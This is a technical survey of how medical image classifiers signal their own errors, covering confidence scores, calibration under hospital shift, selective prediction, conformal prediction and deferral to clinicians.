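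Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant even if the classifier works equally well for everyone. Statistical corrections reduce this risk but make real differences harder to detect. To limit the number of tests, Sutariya and Petersen compare each group only with patients who differ on every attribute that defines it. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over.

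Automated searches compare many patient subgroups and pick out the one with the highest measured error rate. That figure will usually overstate the group's true error rate, because the group ranked worst partly by chance. Testing the same group again on new patients gives a fairer estimate, but for a rare group this means waiting for enough new cases.

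## Tests of whether confidence scores reveal errors

An audit can show which groups of patients a classifier often gets wrong, but a hospital that defers cases has to choose them image by image. For that it needs a confidence score that tends to be lower when the classifier is wrong. The usual measure is the error-detection AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

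### How the main scores work

The most common score is the classifier's own probability for the answer it chose. A network computes a raw score $a_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier gives any class. If a classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.7 and two harmless kinds of mole 0.2 and 0.1, it predicts melanoma with a confidence of 0.7.

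Entropy also takes the other classes into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero if one class has a probability of 1, and highest if all classes are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.04, although the highest probability is 0.5 in both cases. With only two classes, entropy and the maximum softmax probability rank all cases in the same order of confidence.

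Several other scores measure how much the answer varies between repeated attempts. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. It sends the same image through the network $M$ times, often 10 to 30, and averages the probabilities into $\bar{p}$. Users can then take the maximum or the entropy of the average, or calculate the mutual information:

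$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

If every run gives a disease a probability of 0.5, the mutual information is 0 because the runs do not differ, even though the case is ambiguous. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the mutual information is 0.37. An ensemble allows a similar comparison between several networks trained from different random starting points. Test-time augmentation runs a single network on flipped or rotated copies of the image.

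Distance scores ignore the output and compare the image's feature vector $z$ with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$ and $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely the class spreads in each direction. A large distance means that the image resembles none of the classes in the training data.

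A hospital's access to the classifier limits its choice of score. Softmax and entropy scores need only the output probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout needs a network with dropout layers, an ensemble needs several trained networks, and a distance score needs feature vectors from both the training images and the new image. With a product like hChestXR, which returns only a yes or no for each finding, a hospital could at most check whether the answer changes on altered copies of the image.

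### Calibration, unfamiliar images and errors

Researchers often judge a confidence score by its calibration or by how well it identifies images unlike the training data. A score that does well on either test can still be poor at revealing errors.

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can detect errors as well as calibrated ones, because error detection depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated two models that make identical predictions. Model 1's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and always matches its chance of being right. Model 2 compresses the same values into the range from 0.9 to 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2, but the error-detection AUC was 0.82 for both. A hospital could defer the same cases with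 either model by setting a different confidence threshold for each.

Recognizing unfamiliar images, known as out-of-distribution detection, also differs from recognizing errors. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested whether 16 scores could recognize images that had a ruler or annotation, and whether the same scores could recognize wrong diagnoses. The AUCs for two of these scores on one of their networks were:

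| | Unfamiliar images: softmax | Unfamiliar images: distance | Errors: softmax | Errors: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (rulers) | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Breast ultrasound (annotations) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Distance was much better at detecting the unfamiliar images, while softmax was better at detecting errors, though only slightly for skin images. To see why softmax missed the unfamiliar images, Anthony and Kamnitsas covered each ruler or annotation with pixels from the same image and compared the predictions before and after. Some of these marks had raised the classifier's confidence. Deferring low-confidence cases made the remaining predictions more accurate, but among those on marked images, a larger share were right only because of the mark. Such predictions count as correct in the benchmark but could fail at a hospital where the marks are used differently.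 Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score, although this defers more cases.

Results were similar for fetal ultrasound. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained some networks to recognize the part of the fetus in an image and others to recognize the scanner. Scores from the scanner networks worked best for detecting images from other sites, including African sites with less advanced machines. Scores from the anatomy networks generally worked better for deciding which images the anatomy classifier should leave unanswered, since an image from an unfamiliar scanner can still be easy to classify.

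### Benchmarks of error detection

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs on CT, pneumonia on chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and diabetic retinopathy. The error-detection AUC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but none of the other eight scores consistently beat softmax. Ensembles classified more images correctly but were not consistently better at detecting their remaining errors. Softmax was still far from good enough, because with false alarms limited to 20%, the scores missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

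Most of these test images came from the same source as the training images. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) added tests under distribution shift in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that the model gives with high confidence, so nothing flags it. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, they ranked the cases by confidence, found the error rate among the top one, top two, top three and so on, and averaged these rates. If four predictions, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%. If the wrong prediction had the lowest confidence, the average would be 6%.

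The table gives this area as a percentage for softmax and, after the slash, for softmax averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs. Lower values are better.

| | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or batch | New form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 15.3 / 14.9 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | – |
| Skin | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 49.3 / 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 / 12.6 | 55.6 / 56.5 | 32.4 / 31.8 | – |
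| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 / 5.8 | 8.2 / 7.1 | – | 12.1 / 11.5 |

Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better overall than the other scores, but no score reliably prevented silent failures. Results were worst on corrupted microscopy images and on types of skin lesion that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Results also varied within one kind of shift. Monte Carlo dropout helped on brightened chest X-rays but did harm on darkened ones. A score from a branch of the network trained to estimate confidence did best on skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center but fell behind on those from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona.

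The area under the risk-coverage curve rises when a classifier makes more errors, even if its confidence scores rank errors below correct predictions just as well as before, so these figures do not prove that confidence became less informative. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage curves for this reason.

Later work still favours softmax for finding errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that more elaborate scores rarely outperform it. In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) trained small classifiers on frozen encoders using X-rays from Boston and tested them at several sites. The average error-detection AUC was 0.868 for softmax, 0.759 for disagreement within an ensemble, 0.677 for distance to the nearest training images and 0.659 for Mahalanobis distance.

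*SpatialUQ* (2026), by contrast, found that failures usually received higher softmax confidence than other predictions when classifiers built on two frozen encoders, CLIP and BiomedCLIP, were tested on chest X-rays. The AUCs for detecting failures from confidence were 0.095 and 0.206. But the study defines failures as the quarter of images with the worst Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the labels. A quarter of the images therefore count as failures however many diagnoses are correct, so the result is little evidence about whether confidence reveals wrong diagnoses.

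### Keeping confidence calibrated at a new site

A hospital that shows clinicians a probability, or defers every case below a fixed confidence, needs calibration as well. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which Sharma and Tapadiva tried on blood cells. It divides every raw score by a constant $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the overall probability of the correct answers in a separate labelled set. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predictions.

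Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical: breast density, chest X-rays, diabetic retinopathy and tissue slides. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining three models into an ensemble also improved calibration. Both advantages held on source and shifted data. However, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained networks (continued training them on the task), so this result may not apply to frozen encoders.

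Other methods improved calibration on shifted data but often worsened it on source data. For single models, the most effective method was to add about one unrelated texture photograph for every ten images used to fit the temperature. Images that belong to no class plausibly raise the fitted temperature, which lowers the model's confidence. Lower confidence suits new data, where the model makes more errors, but can be too low for source data. In ensembles, adding texture photographs often worsened calibration on both source and shifted data. Calibrating each model before combining them worked better, although calibrating the finished ensemble gave better results on source data.

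Developers cannot choose among such methods by source results alone. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven methods by ECE on models that learn from images paired with text, first on source data and then on shifted data. Over 30 comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.06, so a method's rank on source data did not predict its rank on shifted data.

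### From Stanford to Boston

Temperature scaling can also raise confidence at the new hospital when confidence should fall. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (November 2026), Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They fitted a temperature for each combination of network and finding on 202 other Stanford images, then tested the networks on Boston X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. About 1,800 of these had usable labels for pneumothorax and about 1,700 for pleural effusion.

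| Network and finding | AUC, Stanford → Boston | $T$ | Boston ECE, before → after scaling | Confidence on Boston errors, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.914 → 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.932 → 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.935 → 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
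| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.926 → 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), AUC was between 0.07 and 0.13 lower on the Boston images than on the 202 Stanford images. The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also used the Stanford images to choose which version of each network to keep, which tends to inflate the Stanford AUC. In addition, a consensus of three radiologists supplied the Stanford labels, while the Boston labels were automatic.

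Temperature scaling barely changed ECE in Boston, but it raised the average confidence on wrong predictions in all four cases. It had to, because all four temperatures were below 1. With two possible answers and a decision threshold of 0.5, the confidence in a prediction with raw score $a$ is

$$\sigma(|a|) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|a|}}$$

and scaling changes it to $\sigma(|a|/T)$. If $T$ is below 1, then $|a|/T$ is larger than $|a|$, and confidence rises for every image whose raw score is not exactly zero. The sign of $a$ stays the same, so the same predictions remain wrong, now with more confidence. The four increases are therefore a consequence of one fact, that the networks were underconfident on the 202 Stanford images.

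Correct predictions gain confidence too, so a hospital that defers the least confident 20% of its cases would defer the same ones as before. The harm arises when a hospital uses a fixed threshold. At a temperature of 0.75, a confidence of 0.75 becomes 0.81, so a rule that defers every case below 0.8 would no longer defer that case. Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies report confidence on errors alongside ECE. Reporting confidence on correct predictions as well would be more informative, since only the difference between the two can help a hospital find errors.

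Zhang and colleagues also report that the two networks swapped places on pneumothorax, with DenseNet better at Stanford and ResNet better in Boston. The evidence for this is weak:

| Pneumothorax | ResNet-50: AUC (95% interval) | DenseNet-121: AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 202 images | 0.914 (0.809–0.989) | 0.935 (0.872–0.989) |
| Boston, 1,816 images | 0.836 (0.795–0.875) | 0.810 (0.763–0.852) |
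| Boston, no other findings, 147 images | 0.769 (0.627–0.888) | 0.793 (0.675–0.898) |

The intervals overlap in every row, but there could still be a real difference, because both networks scored the same images and may have done poorly on the same ones. A paired test would account for this by resampling the images and calculating the difference in AUC each time, but the study does not report one. The study reports pneumothorax in 3.5% of CheXpert images. If that figure is for the test set, only about seven of the 202 Stanford images showed one, and DenseNet's lead of 0.021 would disappear if it ranked one of those seven below a further 15% of the images without pneumothorax. DenseNet also did better in Boston on images with no other findings, but these included only 20 pneumothoraces.

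The proposed explanation also rests on few images. Heat maps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of DenseNet's 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms. DenseNet may have learned where pneumothorax tends to appear in the Stanford images, but this explanation cannot confirm a swap that the AUCs leave in doubt.

### Retinal vessels and chest X-rays

Maganti (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, which trained a network to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs and tested it on one familiar dataset and two new ones. The network's overlap with expert-drawn vessels, measured by pixel-level F1, fell from 0.791 on the familiar dataset to 0.727 and 0.726 on the new ones. The error-detection AUC hardly changed, going from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835.

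Each dataset had only 20 to 28 test images, and the AUC varied widely between Maganti's own experiments. For 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout on the familiar test images, it was 0.722 in one comparison and 0.838 in another, a gap several times larger than the change between datasets. Confidence also became less useful for detecting errors under a different kind of shift, slight noise and blur. The error-detection AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.648, and deferring a quarter of the pixels removed 8% of errors instead of 46%.

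The result may also not carry over to classification. The network makes a separate decision for each pixel, and most of its errors lie along the edges of vessels and at their thin tips. Edges are ambiguous on any camera, so low confidence there still indicates likely errors. A classifier makes one decision for the whole image, and if it relies on a shortcut, such as a chest drain, it can misclassify an unambiguous image.

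Chapagai and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from NIH and measured confidence as the raw score's distance from the decision threshold. Among the findings that DenseNet flagged, confidence detected errors with an AUC of 0.646 at NIH, 0.607 at Stanford and 0.685 at two hospitals in Hanoi. As with the retinal vessels, error detection did not consistently get worse at new sites, but here it was much weaker even at NIH. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet's alerts were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%. An additional check of whether a heat map focused on the chest gave no further improvement.

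Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' much higher average of 0.868 covers flagged and unflagged images together. For a rare disease, most errors are false alarms, so a score can appear to find errors partly because it separates flagged from unflagged images. A clinician looking at an alert already knows that the classifier flagged the image, and needs to know whether that alert is wrong.

Even if confidence scores distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones equally well at a new hospital, more errors will be accepted when the classifier makes more of them. For example, a rule might defer 60% of wrong predictions and 20% of correct ones at both hospitals. If 5% of 1,000 predictions are wrong at the first hospital, 20 errors remain among 780 accepted predictions, or 2.6%. If 20% of 1,000 are wrong at the second, 80 errors remain among 720 accepted predictions, or 11%.

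## Theory and tests of abstaining on uncertain cases

Selective prediction means accepting a classifier's confident predictions and deferring the rest. Its theory began with work on character recognition in the 1950s. The method can guarantee a maximum error rate among accepted cases, but only for patients like those used to set the confidence threshold.

### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

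A selective classifier combines a classifier $f$, which gives a diagnosis $f(x)$ for an image $x$, with a selection rule $g$, which accepts or defers that diagnosis. The usual rule compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } \kappa(x) > \gamma \\ 0 \text{ (defer)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Coverage $\phi$ is the share of cases that the rule accepts, and selective risk $R$ is the error rate among them:

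$$\phi = E[g(X)] \qquad R = \frac{E\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \neq Y\}\,g(X)\bigr]}{\phi}$$

Raising $\gamma$ lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots $R$ against $\phi$ for every possible threshold.

Chow's rule gives the best threshold if a wrong diagnosis costs 1 and a deferral costs $\varepsilon$. Answering with the most probable diagnosis has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is wrong, so the classifier should answer only if

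$$1 - \max_k P(Y = k \mid x) < \varepsilon$$

If the loss from an error is ten times the loss from a review, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the hospital should defer every case in which the leading diagnosis has a probability of 90% or less. The rule requires the true probabilities, which are unknown. If a classifier is overconfident at a new hospital, diagnoses it rates at 90% may be correct only 70% of the time, and the hospital will accept cases that it should defer.

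### A guarantee that depends on the patients

Without the true probabilities, a hospital can still choose a threshold from labelled cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a procedure that works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The user chooses a target error rate $r^*$ and a tolerated chance of failure $\delta$. The procedure then searches for a threshold on a labelled sample. For each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for luck in the sample. It looks for the highest coverage at which this bound stays within the target. The result satisfies

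$$P(R \leq r^*) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where the probability refers to the random choice of the labelled sample.

Suppose a hospital fixes one threshold beforehand, then labels $n$ accepted cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of this would be $0.98^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 149$. The hospital therefore needs 149 labelled accepted cases without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

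The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and the future patients come from the same distribution. A new cohort breaks this assumption. Coverage and selective risk are both averages over patients, so both can change even though the threshold stays the same.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, measured these changes on ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. They trained five networks on TN5000, a public set of 5,000 images. Their policy sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if the average probability of cancer falls in a middle range. Otherwise it advises for or against a needle biopsy. They chose the probability thresholds so that at least 95% of its advice for a biopsy and 98% of its advice against one would be correct on a small source sample. They then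 applied a frozen version to 614 images from another public set, TN3K.

| | TN5000 (source) | TN3K (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing cancer | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| PPV of advice to do a biopsy | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| Benign lumps for which the policy advised a biopsy | 10% | 22% |

The radiologists' share of the work doubled, yet the biopsy advice became much less reliable. The lower cancer rate explains only part of this drop in reliability. If the policy had handled benign and malignant lumps as it did at the source, its PPV at the new cancer rate would have been about 83%. The researchers also cropped the images around the lumps differently in the two sets, which may explain some of the remaining drop. The policy advised against a biopsy for only six images, none of which showed cancer.

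A stricter limit on disagreement between the networks raised the PPV on TN3K to 76.6%, still far below the 95% target, and sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist. The thresholds were also unstable on the source dataset, TN5000, because the researchers set them on only 400 images. Across five splits, the probability below which the policy advised against a biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of images sent for review ranged from 23% to 39%.

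### How much a better confidence score could help

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real selection rules with an ideal rule that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all cases, the ideal rule's accuracy at coverage $\phi$ (the share of cases accepted) is 100% when $\phi \leq a$ and $a/\phi$ when $\phi > a$. They call the shortfall from this ideal accuracy the selective-classification gap.

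They trace the gap to ambiguous images, a classifier too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks cases in the wrong order, chance variation in small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. In their tests, the gap grew as the shift became stronger. One test used Camelyon17, where the classifier has to find cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

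Recalibration does little to close the gap, because most methods keep the cases in the same order of confidence. Ensembles can change the order, and they narrowed the gap most in tests on everyday photographs. But in the medical benchmarks in the previous section, ensembles were not consistently better at finding errors.

With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose one image has raw scores of 10, 9 and 0 for three diagnoses, and another has 10, 8.5 and 8.5. At a temperature of 1, the softmax confidence is 0.73 for the first image and 0.69 for the second. At a temperature of 0.5, it is 0.88 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so a hospital would now defer the first image before the second.

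Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) avoid this in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* by using the difference between the two highest raw scores as the confidence. In the example, the differences are 1 and 1.5, and rescaling cannot change which is larger. They also propose a version that measures how far the image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

Their other contribution is to test abstention on several sources of error at once: familiar images, altered images, and images of things the classifier has no label for. When they mixed ordinary photographs with images from unknown classes, most scores failed at very low coverage, with the error rate among the few most confident predictions rising almost to the level without abstention. With the two new scores, the error rate fell steadily as coverage decreased.

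Liang and colleagues tested no medical images, so the benefit for medical imaging is uncertain. For a yes-or-no finding, the difference between the two raw scores ranks cases in the same order as softmax, so using it instead would change nothing. They also judged scores by their whole risk-coverage curves and left the choice of threshold to future work. Even with a better score, the thyroid researchers would not have known which threshold to use on TN3K.

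### Why abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy and still make the accepted predictions less reliable for some patients. Here is an invented example with 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct without abstention | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Accepted | 500 | 40 | 540 |
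| Correct among accepted | 490 (98%) | 20 (50%) | 510 (94%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, but accuracy in group B falls from 60% to 50%. The hospital accepts fewer wrong predictions in group B, 20 instead of 40, but accuracy still falls because the rule also defers two-thirds of the correct ones.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this through the distribution of margins. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 means the classifier is completely unsure. The margin $M$ is the confidence if the prediction is correct, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At threshold $\gamma$, the rule accepts correct predictions with a margin of at least $\gamma$ and wrong ones with a margin of at most $-\gamma$, so the accuracy of the accepted cases is

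$$A(\gamma) = \frac{P(M \geq \gamma)}{P(M \geq \gamma) + P(M \leq -\gamma)}$$

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy of accepted cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy when accuracy starts at 50% or more, and steadily reduces it otherwise. Abstention can also widen the accuracy gap between two groups while raising accuracy in both. In the table, the gap between the groups with average margins of 1 and 0.25 grows from 24.2 to 27.4 percentage points.

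Group B in the invented example started at 60% and still got worse, so its margins cannot follow a bell curve. The group must have a disproportionate number of confident errors, which a shortcut can produce.

Jones and colleagues tested such a shortcut on chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Their network had to detect pleural effusion and, like the pneumothorax classifier described earlier, could rely on chest drains to do so. They selected the training images so that in 90% of them, an effusion and a drain or other support device were either both present or both absent. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images showed an effusion without a device. The network was least accurate on this group. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved, but accuracy on this group rose and then fell.

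The researchers also compared real abstention with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions but chooses them without regard to group. In the invented example, this rule would keep 510 of the 870 correct predictions and 30 of the 130 wrong ones, and accuracy in group B would be about 79% instead of 50%. On the X-rays, real abstention did worse than this rule for the weakest group at every threshold. The effect may be smaller in ordinary collections, because the researchers had deliberately strengthened the shortcut.

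Training the network to minimize the error of its worst group largely solved the problem. Accuracy in that group then improved as coverage fell, although on X-rays it remained slightly below that of the hypothetical rule. This method requires group labels for the training images, and a hospital cannot apply it to a frozen classifier.

### Conformal prediction

A classifier can also express doubt by returning several possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction builds a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In this method, coverage means the share of cases whose set contains the true label. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, describe the standard version, called split conformal prediction:

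1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits the image badly, such as $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each of $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
3. For a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, set the threshold $\hat{q}$ to the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest.
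4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.75, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.25. A skin lesion with probabilities of 0.6 for a harmless mole, 0.3 for melanoma and 0.1 for a wart would get the set {mole, melanoma}.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The new image's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces large prediction sets.

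The 90% is an average over all patients. If the sets contain the true label for 93% of group A and 63% of group B in the invented hospital, the average is 90%. At another hospital, where half the patients belong to group B, the average would be 78%, even if patients within each group looked the same as before. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that no method can guarantee useful sets for every possible kind of patient from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

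### Conformal prediction on medical images

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the limits of conformal prediction on Camelyon17 slides. They trained networks to recognize cancer in tissue patches from three clinics and calibrated the prediction sets on 1,000 patches. The sets included the correct label at the target rate on other patches from the same clinics, but below that rate on patches from two new clinics. The rate also fell below the target when they changed only the proportions of healthy and cancerous patches from the original clinics.

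Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored the intended coverage. A hospital may need more than 1,000 patches, because the dataset came from only 50 annotated slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other.

Coverage also differed between diagnoses when there was no distribution shift. On HAM10000, a public dataset of skin images with seven diagnoses, the prediction sets met the overall target for how often they should contain the true label. They exceeded that target for ordinary moles but fell short of it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma.

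Some researchers have used conformal prediction to decide which cases to accept, keeping only those whose prediction set contains a single label. Mehrtens and colleagues object that the method does not control accuracy on those cases. With two possible diagnoses, a classifier could reach 90% coverage by giving a correct single label in 80% of cases, a wrong one in 10% and both labels in 10%, in which case 89% of the accepted cases would be correct. Another classifier could reach the same coverage by giving both labels in 90% of cases and a wrong single label in the rest, and every accepted case would then be wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend selective prediction with a guarantee on the accepted cases.

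*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction (2026)* reports a failure outside imaging. When researchers applied kidney disease models to a new group of patients, coverage fell from 97% to as low as 22%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. The researchers recommend using a fall in coverage as a warning of distribution shift, but a hospital can calculate coverage only once it knows the correct diagnoses.

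### Repairs for subgroups and rare diseases

The most direct fix is to set a separate threshold for each group or diagnosis, but this requires enough labelled cases in each one. For 95% coverage, if a group has fewer than 19 calibration cases, the position calculated in step 3 is beyond the end of the list. The method must then return every possible label for every patient in that group, which always includes the correct label but gives a doctor no useful information.

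*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) adds separate thresholds for individual diagnoses only where they seem necessary. The method works with frozen models that match images to written descriptions of diseases. It uses one set of labelled images to find diagnoses with low coverage, and by default includes those with too few images. It then calculates a threshold for each of these diagnoses on different images and applies it wherever it is looser than the general threshold. A separate check defers images that look too unfamiliar.

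They calibrated one such model on HAM10000 and tested it on another collection, ISIC 2019. With an existing conformal method, coverage of the accepted cases was 96.4% overall but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin lesion. The new method raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. Its guarantee assumes that, within each protected diagnosis, the accepted new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A new camera can break this assumption, so the guarantee does not apply to the ISIC 2019 result, and coverage might be lower at another clinic.

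Zhong and colleagues try to improve coverage for unlabelled subgroups. Their method learns several typical distributions of the conformal score and represents each patient as a mixture of them. It converts the patient's scores into percentiles of that mixture and applies a single threshold to the percentiles. In tests on simulated and clinical data, this reduced differences in coverage between subgroups without making the prediction sets larger than those of competing methods. Under exchangeability, the guarantee of average coverage holds even if the learned distributions are poor. The improvement for subgroups isn't guaranteed because it depends on how well those distributions match the real ones.

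Neither repair restores the guarantee at a new hospital. Wang, Bakman and colleagues' method can do so if the new patients are a different mixture of the same known subpopulations. It trains a second classifier to estimate which subpopulation a new image comes from, then gives more weight to calibration cases from that subpopulation. This works if the second classifier estimates the mixture well. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, distinguishes such a change of mixture from a move to a site absent from the training data. If the new hospital's scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set, no weighting of the old cases can represent them.

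### When abstention helps

Abstention makes the accepted predictions more reliable if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones within each group of patients. A rise in overall accuracy is weak evidence of this, as group B shows. Accuracy can also rise without abstention catching any missed disease. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a classifier flags 15 of them along with 45 healthy patients, for an accuracy of 95%. If it is least confident about the patients it flags, a hospital might defer those 60 cases, which it would have reviewed anyway, and accept the other 940 predictions. Accuracy among the accepted cases would be 99.5%, but they would include all five ill patients the classifier missed.

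To detect such problems, a hospital can have experts label a random sample of accepted cases and count the errors separately for ill patients and for each important group. To support an error rate below 2% in each group, the hospital would need 149 error-free cases from that group among its own patients. For a group that makes up 5% of accepted cases, a random sample would have to include about 3,000 patients. Sampling more heavily from that group would reduce the number of cases to label, but only if the hospital knows who belongs to it.

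## Studies of deferral to clinicians

Abstention depends only on the classifier's uncertainty. This is a poor basis for deferral if clinicians are no more accurate than the classifier on the uncertain cases, or if they are more accurate on some cases where the classifier is confident. Learned deferral instead uses a component called a router, which estimates whether the classifier or the clinician is more likely to be right on each case and chooses between them.

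### Comparing the classifier with the clinician

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat the classifier and the clinician as one system and count the errors of the pair. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's diagnosis and $M$ the clinician's, and let $r(x) = 1$ if the router defers the case. The expected error rate is

$$L(f, r) = E\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \neq Y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=0\} + \mathbf{1}\{M \neq Y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=1\}\bigr]$$

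The best possible router defers a case if

$$\max_k P(Y = k \mid x) \leq P(M = Y \mid x)$$

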